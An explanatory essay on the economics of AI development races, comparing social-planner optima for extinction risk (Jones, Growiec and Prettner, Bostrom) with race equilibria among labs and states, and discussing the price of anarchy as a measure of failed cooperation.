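# Uses of social-planner optima in AI policy when no global planner exists

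## The planner in economic models and the actors who decide on AI

In economics, a social planner is an imagined single decision-maker who controls every actor's choices and maximizes a stated measure of total welfare. Economists invented the planner to work out the best outcome people could achieve with existing technology and resources, before considering institutions. This outcome is called the first-best optimum. Because only technology and resources limit the choice, the planner does not have to win votes, persuade rivals or catch cheats.

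Economists use a planner partly for convenience. In a textbook market with full competition, where no trade harms or benefits a bystander, some planner would also choose the market outcome. Economists can then learn how the market behaves by solving the planner's problem, which is usually easier. When actors harm one another, the two outcomes differ, and the difference measures what people lose by deciding separately. Catastrophic risk from AI is a harm of this kind. Markus' Academy's *The A.I. Dilemma*, the summary of a 2023 lecture by the Stanford economist Chad Jones, describes a planner who chooses how many years to run AI, when each year adds both to consumption and to the chance of human extinction. This planner weighs the benefits and dangers to everyone and has no rivals.

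Outside the model, several companies and at least two large states compete, and each makes for itself the decisions that Jones gives to his planner. An optimum that nobody can carry out could serve as a yardstick or a target, or it could be a distraction. As a yardstick, it only needs to show roughly how much welfare is lost when actors decide separately, and nobody has to reach it. A target has to meet a harder test, because governments would set taxes or write treaties to move toward it, and a partial move toward the first best can leave everyone worse off (the subject of second-best theory). The optimum is a distraction if the computed number depends mostly on what the economist chose to count as welfare, or describes a choice that no real government will ever face, because the time spent refining it could go to better questions.

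### Who can bind whom at the end of 2026

A government can bind the companies in its own market, as the European Union did with its AI Act of 2024. The Act covers developers that offer general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, on the EU market. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under the Act, these enforcement powers begin in August 2026. They give the Commission authority over any company that wants European customers, but the Act does not limit how fast a developer may advance, and the Commission has no authority over a model that its developer keeps out of Europe.

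The United States has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the one-page text calls for four layers of control. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team is to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator is to check it again, and an independent board committee is to oversee all of this. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The text allows that its measures may later become law. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting with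 Trump but did not sign.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, so the companies keep much freedom over how strict the checks will be. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a later meeting, on 3 December, to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

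Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that the Accord sets no penalties and does not address how fast companies develop. These omissions matter more for the economics than the Accord's provisions. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model in which each company chooses how much of its computing power to put into making its AI systems more capable. In that model, audits can lower risk by raising safety effort, but they do not slow the race because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up. This is a deduction from the model's assumptions, which leave each company free to choose how much computing power it puts into capability research. The Accord is too new for anyone to have observed its effects, but the deduction is simple enough that it would hold under many changes to the model.

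In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI companies should slow down by themselves. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the proposal as slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbent firms and their profits.

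This kind of support does not commit anyone to a particular speed. The news agency ANI reported that month that Amodei had set out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. A company can take in evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but Fudenberg and Koh point out that each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. By the end of the month, all four men's companies had signed an Accord with no clause on speed.

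There is even less coordination between states. China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry. The two sides agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November, and a Caixin opinion piece of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), described the session as upcoming. Both pieces were published before the session was due, so they don't show whether the delegations met.

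The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who led the American side in September, described the purpose of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and warned against "illusions" about their differences. Either country could exchange this information while still developing AI at full speed.

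Trump and Xi Jinping went a little further when they met in Shenzhen later that month. Trump told reporters on 20 November that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when they would be negotiated. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent gave one specific point, that no major military operation should start without a human involved. He added that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

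Washington has one means of slowing Chinese developers without their consent. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models. Whether or not he is right, slowing a rival to stay ahead is a way of competing in the race. A planner with authority over both countries would care which one led only if that affected total welfare.

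### Why separate decisions produce a faster race

A race equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer or state gains by changing its own choice alone. It can occur even when no one is ignorant or reckless. Every actor may understand that all of them would do better at a slower speed, and still be worse off if it alone slows down.

Two forces make such a race faster than the planner would choose. The first is the hazard externality, the part of the catastrophe risk from an actor's speed that falls on others and that the actor ignores. A hazard, in this literature, is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month, which adds up to a probability of about 11 percent over a year. In his model, a catastrophe at any one lab destroys what every lab stood to gain. A lab deciding whether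 to speed up considers its own potential loss, which restrains it somewhat, but ignores the losses of the other labs. With three identical labs, each takes into account only a third of the danger it adds to the industry.

The other force, the contest effect, is the private gain an actor makes by getting ahead at its rivals' expense, which adds nothing to the total. Gan models it as a commercial prize that the labs divide according to when each reaches a very advanced system. A lab that gets there a month before the others takes a larger share, but if all of them get there a month sooner, the shares stay the same. The contest effect excludes benefits of speed that are gains to the world, such as a medicine reaching patients a year earlier, which the planner counts in full.

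Separate decisions need not end in a race. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that observe each other and can change speed at any time, while both face a danger that would end their profits. They mainly examine equilibria in which each firm responds to the current state of the race. When the danger is low, the only such equilibrium is racing. At intermediate levels, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and when the danger is high enough, only restraint is. So the absence of a planner does not by itself prove that actors will go too fast, but any restraint has to rest on their own interests.

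### A constructed race among four actors

A small example with invented numbers makes these terms exact. Four identical actors make up the whole world, so that their payoffs together are total welfare. Each picks a speed of AI development, x, and receives

10x − x²/2 − (the sum of all four speeds) + (x − the average speed of the other three).

The first part, 10x − x²/2, is what the actor gains from its own AI after paying for it. It rises with speed at a decreasing rate and peaks at a speed of 10. The sum of all four speeds is the shared harm, which represents the expected loss from catastrophe. When any actor increases its speed by one unit, each of the four actors loses one point. The three points lost by the other actors are the hazard externality. The last bracket is the contest, in which an actor gains a point for each unit by which it exceeds its rivals' average speed and loses a point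 for each unit by which it falls short. The four actors' contest terms sum to zero at any speeds.

In the race equilibrium, no actor can raise its payoff by changing its own speed. As an actor's speed x increases, its own benefit changes at the rate 10 − x, the shared harm lowers its payoff at the rate 1, and the contest raises it at the rate 1. The sum is 10 − x, which is zero at a speed of 10. This sum does not depend on the rivals' speeds, so 10 is the best choice whatever the others do, and all four choose it. Each actor then receives 100 − 50 − 40 + 0 = 10, and the total is 40. In richer models, including that of Fudenberg and Koh, the best speed depends on what rivals do.

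The planner chooses speeds to maximize the sum of all four payoffs. The contest gains and losses cancel in that sum, and each unit of speed subtracts the full 4 points of harm. Raising one actor's speed x therefore changes the total at the rate 10 − x − 4, which is zero at x = 6. At that speed, each actor receives 60 − 18 − 24 + 0 = 18, and the total is 72.

| For each actor | Race equilibrium (speed 10) | First-best optimum (speed 6) |
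|---|---|---|
| Benefit from its own AI | 50 | 42 |
| Shared harm | −40 | −24 |
| Contest | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff | 10 | 18 |
| Total for all four | 40 | 72 |

The planner gives up 8 points of benefit per actor to avoid 16 points of harm. Some harm remains at the optimum because slowing down further would lose more benefit than the harm it prevented. The two outcomes differ by four units of speed, three due to the hazard externality and one due to the contest. Those proportions, and the ratio of the two totals, which economists and computer scientists call the price of anarchy, depend on the numbers chosen for this example and are not estimates for the real race.

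A common rule, meaning one limit on speed or risk that binds every developer, would achieve the optimum in this example if it held all four actors to a speed of 6. This works because the example assumes that nobody else exists. Gan's common rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff, and he distinguishes it from a social optimum because it leaves out the benefits to consumers and the losses that a catastrophe would inflict on everyone outside the industry. Companies that agreed on the speed best for themselves could still be going too fast or too slowly for the public.

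Every actor in the example prefers the planner's outcome to the race, 18 points to 10. But if all four are at a speed of 6, an actor that returns to 10 while the others stay at 6 gets 100 − 50 − 28 + 4 = 26 points. In a race where all four go at 10, an actor that slows to 6 alone gets 2 points instead of 10.

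## How an optimal level of AI risk is computed

In the four-actor example, the planner's choice took a few lines of algebra because benefit and harm were measured in the same invented points. For real AI, the planner has to weigh extra consumption against a chance that everyone dies, and the two need a common unit. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, uses the value people place on a year of life as that unit. He worked through the calculation in a November 2023 working paper, which he also presented at Markus' Academy.

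The planner runs the AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, which Jones sets at 10 percent, and each year carries a hazard δ that everybody dies. After T years consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). To keep the problem small, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. Expected welfare is then

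e^(−δT) × N × u(c) / ρ.

Every generation has N people. Utility, u(c), is the wellbeing a person gets from a year of consuming c, and being dead counts as zero. The discount rate ρ is the rate at which the planner gives less weight to wellbeing further in the future.

Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as δ × v(c) is smaller than g, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c) and u′(c) is the wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. Since v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption, the planner compares the expected loss of life with the gain in growth, and stops when v(c) rises to g/δ. N and ρ appear on both sides and cancel, so neither population size nor the discount rate affects the answer in this version.

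For the United States, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, which makes v roughly 6. With 10 percent growth and a hazard of 1 percent a year, g/δ is 10. The AI is therefore worth running today, and will remain so until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. At γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. Above 1, utility has an upper limit, however much consumption grows. With log utility, v reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings the accumulated chance of extinction to 33 percent. At γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to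 today's. It reaches 10 when consumption is 57 percent higher than today, after 4.5 years and an accumulated chance of extinction of 4 percent.

Jones calls his hazard figures "completely made up", and the result depends on them as much as on curvature. At 2 percent a year, g/δ is only 5, which is below 6, so the planner never switches the AI on for any value of γ in his table. The hazard has to be below about 1.7 percent for the planner to use the AI at all. With log utility and a hazard of 0.5 percent, the planner runs the AI for 140 years and accepts a total risk of 50 percent. A safer AI leads to a larger accepted risk because it is worth running for longer. The optimal risk in this model results from the rule for when to stop, so a regulator could not use it as a safety standard without knowing the hazard.

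### A one-time gamble and longer lives

In Jones's second version, the planner faces a single gamble when it adopts AI, so Jones doesn't have to guess the yearly hazard. Jones computes the largest probability of extinction at which adoption still raises expected welfare. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date, including people born later, and discounts it at 1 percent a year after allowing for births.

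When γ = 2, the future without AI is worth 325 years of today's consumption per person, and the future with AI and 10 percent growth is worth about 342. The planner accepts up to a 4.9 percent risk of losing the AI future, because at that risk its expected value falls to 325. Because utility has a ceiling, even infinite consumption from the first day would raise the value only to 350 and the tolerated risk only to 7.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the future with 10 percent growth is worth 458, and the planner accepts a risk of 29 percent.

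| Curvature γ | Years of use, 1% yearly hazard | Total risk accepted | One-time risk accepted, 10% growth | The same, infinite consumption | The same, 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 for one-time risks) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as the risk. The planner counts a death from cancer the same as a death caused by AI. This assumes that the death of a tenth of the population is as bad as a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, which could lead to lower limits.

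Caring more about future generations can make a planner far more cautious about AI or far less so, depending on a guess about how much AI will reduce mortality. When Jones gives the future more weight by lowering the net discount rate from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, the tolerated risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does nothing for health. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the tolerated risk from 30 to 91 percent. Jones also checks whether this increase depends on population growth, since he holds the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. In a simpler case where the same number of people are born every year, a doubled lifespan still justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

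### How much to spend on making AI safer

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend to make it less dangerous. The decision-maker is an average American who divides income between consumption and safety during a ten-year "time of perils", at the end of which the catastrophe either happens or does not. The calculation counts only this person's remaining life, with no weight on future generations, and uses a discount factor of 0.99 a year. The path of income is fixed in advance, so spending on safety does not slow growth.

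US agencies value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). How much of this sum people should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's condition, the share of income spent on safety, divided by the share left for consumption, equals the product of three numbers: the percentage fall in risk from 1 percent more spending, the risk itself, and the value of remaining life in years of consumption. With values he considers low, the product is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent.

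The full calibration starts from a 1 percent risk of extinction over the decade. Half of that risk would remain however much people spent, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which brings the risk down from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones also changes one input at a time:

| Input changed | Baseline | Changed to | Optimal share of GDP (baseline 15.8%) |
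|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 1% | 0.5% / 2% | 8.3% / 23.2% |
| Share of risk that money can remove | 50% | 20% / 80% | 5.9% / 20.8% |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 50% | 20% / 80% | 7.2% / 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million / $15 million | 8.3% / 20.2% |
| Years until the risk comes due | 10 | 5 / 20 | 16.9% / 10.2% |
| Future generations counted | none | one, the size of today's population | 29.5% |

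More effective spending can lower the optimum, as in the third row, because a smaller sum then removes most of the risk. The optimum can also fall to zero at extreme parameter values, such as an initial risk of 0.1 percent with everything else at the baseline, even though the shares in the table look fairly stable.

To account for uncertainty in all the inputs at once, Jones drew 10 million random combinations, with the risk ranging from 0 to 2 percent and the removable share from 0 to 100 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the draws and zero in 33 percent. When the risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they do not mean there is a 65 percent probability that large spending is justified.

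Jones concludes that people are very likely underinvesting in safety, even from a purely selfish point of view. The paper does not measure current spending, and his July 2025 slides list the amount spent, the evidence that it works, and competition between developers as open questions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites an estimate that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Spending has surely grown since then, but 1 percent of US GDP is more than $250 billion a year. With a gap that wide, the conclusion would hold even if the assumed value of a life were far off. It depends much more on whether extra money buys more than a tiny amount of safety, which nobody has measured.

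### A planner in a first-best world

Growiec and Prettner return to the question of whether to build the technology at all, given the probability that AI leads to human extinction or permanent loss of control. They compare a future in which people keep making the main decisions and the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year with one in which AI takes over those decisions and growth rises to between 5 and 40 percent. They write that in "a first-best world" a benevolent planner would compare total welfare in the two futures and steer toward the better one. They do not expect this to happen, and think the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, who may be unusually tolerant of risk or feel forced by competition to gamble.

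The planner considers humanity's total consumption and ignores how it is distributed. Population growth is fixed, so it can be folded into the discount rate, which ranges from 0.2 to 5 percent. In the preferred case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and AI brings growth of 30 percent. The planner would then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. With log utility (γ = 1) the limit is 45 percent, and at γ = 2 it is about 0.001 percent. At γ = 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Growth matters far less than γ. At γ = 1.5, raising growth from 5 to 40 percent moves the limit from 0.11 to 0.30 percent.

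Growiec and Prettner's limits are far stricter than Jones's, mostly because the two papers value life differently. At γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, Jones's limit is 4.9 percent and theirs is less than 0.001 percent. Jones resets his utility function for each γ so that a year of life is always worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed for survival. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption at γ = 1.5. With Jones's ratio of six, the tolerated risk in their preferred case would be about 16 percent instead of 0.28 percent. It would still fall as γ rises, from 59 percent with log utility to 8 percent at γ = 2, but much less steeply. Much of the apparent effect of risk aversion in their tables therefore comes from the value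 of life rising with γ, to levels that the US figures do not support.

The analysis also covers extinction that comes later. In the preferred case, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. With log utility, the minimum is 42 years. If nobody can stop AI, the log-utility planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. That is much more than Jones's 15.8 percent, but it eliminates a larger risk, while Jones's spending lasts ten years and removes a third of a smaller one.

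### When to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates that a much higher risk is tolerable if only people alive now are counted. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The average person has about 40 years left. If AI cured ageing and held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching immediately would then lengthen the average life as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the probability that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 percent.

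Existing people's interests do not always favour an immediate launch, because safety work may lower the risk while they wait. Waiting also has a price, since people go on dying of ordinary causes. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate before launch and a steady yearly fall in the risk, and computes the best delay. The rows below add one assumption at a time, for safety work that cuts the risk by 10 percent a year:

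| Assumptions | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
| Also, extra years of life are worth less the more a person has | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay here because it shrinks the value of centuries far in the future, while the danger of dying at launch is near. The last row also adds curvature, but applies it to years of life, whereas Jones applies it to consumption. The recommended launch time varies most when safety work achieves nothing. According to Bostrom, if the risk is then 50 percent, people should launch immediately if they do not discount, never if they discount at 3 percent, and immediately if they discount at 3 percent but expect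 life to be twice as good after launch.

Leaving future generations out of the calculation favors moving faster. *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger ones. Bostrom leaves the analysis that includes all future people for later work, and advises readers of the online version against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers".

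In a later model, Bostrom fixes the date when artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) becomes available, partly because competition drives investment and makes that date hard to change. Leaders choose only how long to pause before using it widely. He assumes that safety work goes fastest just after the system becomes available, when researchers can study it in finished form, and the best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years. When the planner can also choose the arrival date, it is often best to speed up development and pause at the end. He adds that a badly executed pause could do more harm than good.

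### What the models leave out

These calculations assume that a single decision applies to everyone. When Jones's planner stops after 4.5 years, all use of dangerous AI ends and the hazard falls to zero. A lab that stops alone removes only its own contribution to the hazard, while its rivals continue. Jones acknowledges this in the conclusion of his spending paper, where he calls the externalities from the labs' actions "huge" and says the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient, but he does not model that outcome.

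These models also leave out a developer's lead over its rivals. A developer whose nearest rival is two years behind could take Bostrom's eight-month delay and still be first. If the rival is two months behind, the developer loses first place by taking the same delay, and the rival may launch before the safety work is done. Models of the AI race take this lead into account.

The calculation also leaves out enforcement. A planner who refuses to build AI loses only the growth it would have brought, and the refusal lasts forever. Growiec and Prettner doubt that it could. They think an unused technology that promised such gains would tempt someone to use it, and that even if the United States ended the race among its own companies, the effort would fail without China's cooperation. Yet they measure every risk against a future without a takeover, which assumes that everybody holds back.

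The models also largely leave out who receives the gains. Jones observes that poor people would be more willing to gamble than rich people, since extra consumption means more to them, and Bostrom adds that the old and the sick should also want an early launch. Both points assume that the people who take the risk receive the benefits. In Jones's case with γ = 2, everyone's consumption rises by 57 percent in return for a 4 percent risk of extinction. If a tenth of the population received the whole increase, the gain in total utility would be less than a quarter as large, and the same planner would reject the gamble.

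## The price of anarchy as a measure of what failed cooperation costs

In the four-actor example, each actor receives 10 points in the race and 18 at the planner's optimum, a loss of 8 points per actor. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the optimum to the race outcome, here 1.8. Computer scientists devised it for systems like the Internet, which nobody runs as a whole, so it seems well suited to an AI race without a planner. But the ratio only makes sense if the welfare scale has a meaningful zero, and people disagree about where zero lies when one of the outcomes is human extinction.

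### The worst equilibrium and the best

Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the measure in 1999 as the "coordination ratio", and Papadimitriou renamed it the "price of anarchy" two years later. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009), the journal version of their paper, defines it as the ratio between the worst possible Nash equilibrium and the social optimum. They wanted to measure what a system loses because its users do not coordinate, much as computer scientists measure what an algorithm loses for lack of information or computing power.

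When the players have costs, such as delays, the price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. When the measure is welfare, it is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium, as in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018). Under both definitions, a value of 1 means that acting separately causes no loss, and higher values mean larger losses.

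When a game has several equilibria, the price of anarchy is based on the worst one and the price of stability on the best. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, gives an example where the two measures differ widely. Each of k users needs a connection and can choose either a link that costs 1 or a link that costs k. Users who choose the same link split its cost equally. If everyone takes the cheap link, they pay 1 in total, which is the optimum and also an equilibrium. If everyone takes the expensive link, each pays 1, and a user who switched to the cheap link alone would also pay 1. Nobody gains by switching, so this is also an equilibrium, with a total cost of k. The price of anarchy is therefore k, while the price of stability is 1.

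Anshelevich and colleagues describe the best equilibrium as the best solution that someone can propose to the users without any of them defecting. Fudenberg and Koh found that at intermediate levels of danger, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria for AI companies, so the companies could move from the worse equilibrium to the better one by agreement, without enforcement. The four-actor example has only one equilibrium, so both prices are 1.8 and a non-binding agreement would not improve the outcome.

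### Pigou's two roads

The standard example of a price of anarchy goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who discussed it in 1920. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, present it as a choice between two roads connecting the same two towns. The long road always takes one hour. The short road takes x hours, where x is the share of all drivers who use it. Since x is never more than 1, the short road is never slower than the long one, so everybody takes it and spends an hour driving.

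A planner would split the traffic evenly between the two roads. The average travel time in hours is x × x for those on the short road plus (1 − x) × 1 for those on the long road, or x² − x + 1. This is lowest at x = ½, where the average is ¾ of an hour. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by ¾, or 4/3, and the difference is 15 minutes per driver.

Drivers crowd onto the short road because each considers only their own trip, which takes x hours. One more driver also slows down everyone already on the road, which adds another x hours in total. The planner counts both, and stops sending cars there when 2x reaches the one hour the long road takes. The delay that drivers ignore is the same kind of externality as the hazard an AI developer imposes on others.

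### What a bound over many games adds

In Pigou's two-road example, selfish driving makes total travel time 4/3 of the minimum possible. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that this ratio is also the maximum for any network where the delay on each road rises linearly with traffic. Calculating the ratio for a single game requires getting all of its numbers right, but the bound is useful even when the details of the network are unknown. A city whose roads meet the linear condition can conclude, without measuring any of them, that taking control of every car would save at most a quarter of total travel time.

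However, a bound holds only for the class of delay functions it was derived for. If the short road takes x¹⁰ hours instead of x, it stays fast until it is nearly full, but everybody still takes it and spends an hour. The planner now moves only 21 percent of the drivers to the long road, and the average time falls to 0.28 hours, for a price of anarchy of 3.5. With still steeper delays, the price of anarchy grows without limit. A bound for AI races would therefore require knowing how steeply the danger rises with speed, which nobody knows.

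The worst case in a class can also be much worse than what people experience. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* (2019) cites a study by Monnot and colleagues of many students' commutes in Singapore, where the price of anarchy was low and far from the theoretical worst case. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved that the equilibria behind the worst-case figures are unstable in congestion games, in which a limited number of players share resources such as roads. Players who learn from experience move away from these equilibria, so the worst-case bound may describe outcomes that would almost never occur.

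The price of anarchy has no upper bound in games like the four-actor example. In the original version, each unit of speed does 1 point of harm to every actor. If the harm is 1.2 points, each actor gets 2.9 points in the race and 13.5 at the optimum, and the ratio rises from 1.8 to 4.6. As the harm increases from 1 point toward 1.29, the race payoff falls to zero and the ratio goes to infinity, but the difference between the two payoffs grows only from 8 points to about 12.

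### How the ratio depends on the zero

The ratio can change even when the race doesn't. Suppose every actor gets an extra 100 points whatever anyone does, perhaps because the economist now counts income from the rest of the economy. The actors still race at a speed of 10 and the planner still chooses 6, because adding a constant doesn't change anyone's best choice.

| Added to every payoff | Optimum, per actor | Race, per actor | Ratio | Difference |
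|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 10 | 1.8 | 8 |
| +100 | 118 | 110 | 1.07 | 8 |
| −9 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| −12 | 6 | −2 | meaningless | 8 |

An economist could report any of these ratios by changing only the bookkeeping. Piliouras and colleagues proved that this problem also affects congestion games with just two players, where changes to the cost formulas can make the price of anarchy arbitrarily large without affecting how the players learn or behave.

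Computer scientists rule out the last row of the table by assumption. Roughgarden and Tardos consider only objectives that are never negative, and the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* assumes that social welfare is always positive when it describes the ratio. This is reasonable for travel times, which can't be negative. When payoffs only express which outcomes a player prefers, Roughgarden and Tardos consider it more appropriate to make the qualitative statement that some other outcome would be better for everyone, which is true in every row of the table.

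The difference, however, depends on the units. If the economist multiplies all payoffs by ten, the difference becomes 80 and the ratio stays at 1.8. The share of the gap that a policy closes depends on neither the unit nor the choice of zero. A common rule that held all four actors to a speed of 8 would give each of them 16 points, which closes 6 of the 8 points between the race and the optimum, or 75 percent. This share is useful for comparing policies, but it cannot show whether the gap was worth closing.

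### The zero when extinction is possible

Suppose that an AI race carries a 20 percent chance of extinction, that cooperation would reduce it to 4 percent, and that survivors would be equally well off either way. If survival is worth 100 and extinction 0, expected welfare is 80 in the race and 96 with cooperation, a ratio of 1.2. Subtracting 80 from both values makes survival worth 20 and extinction −80. Expected welfare is then 0 in the race and 16 with cooperation, so the ratio is infinite, although the gap between survival and extinction is still 100 and cooperation still raises expected welfare by 16.

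People also disagree about how bad extinction is, and no choice of measure removes that disagreement. Jones's planner treats it as the sum of individual deaths, but many people consider it worse. Someone who keeps survival at 100 but values extinction at −300, because of all the people who would never be born, gets 20 for the race and 84 for cooperation. The ratio is then 4.2, and the difference grows from 16 to 64. In a model where safety requires giving something up, this person's planner would also accept less risk, which would change the optimum.

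A low ratio can also make a serious loss look small. Roughgarden and Tardos regard selfish behavior as benign when the price of anarchy is close to 1. If extinction is assigned a value of zero, the race above has a price of anarchy of 1.2, which is lower than that of Pigou's two roads, even though it corresponds to an extra 16 percent chance that everybody dies.

### The Invariant Price of Anarchy

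In *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, Shilov, He and colleagues (2025) propose a corrected version of the measure for traffic planning. They assign each traveller a reservation cost, the cost at which that person would stay at home. The traveller's gain is the reservation cost minus the actual cost of the trip. The new price of anarchy compares gains at the optimum with gains in the worst equilibrium.

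Pigou's roads show how measuring gains from a reservation cost deals with the choice of zero. If all drivers must first spend an hour on an approach road, the usual price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 2 divided by 1¾, or about 1.14, even though the short road is just as congested. Now suppose drivers would accept at most three hours for the rest of the trip. Measured from that reservation cost, their average gain is 2 hours in equilibrium and 2¼ at the optimum, a ratio of 1.125. Counting the approach road adds an hour to both the trip and the reservation cost, so the gains and the ratio stay the same.

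The planner must also state how far people's gains can be compared. If the gains have a common unit, such as money, the planner can add them up. A planner who dislikes inequality can give more weight to people with small gains, or in the extreme case look only at the person who gains least. If the gains have no common unit, *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) multiplies them instead. Tripling the scale of one person's gains then triples the product both at the optimum and in equilibrium, so the ratio between them stays the same. In a two-player game from the paper, tripling one player's payoffs moves the ratio of sums from 1.5 to 1.625, while the ratio of products stays at 2.25.

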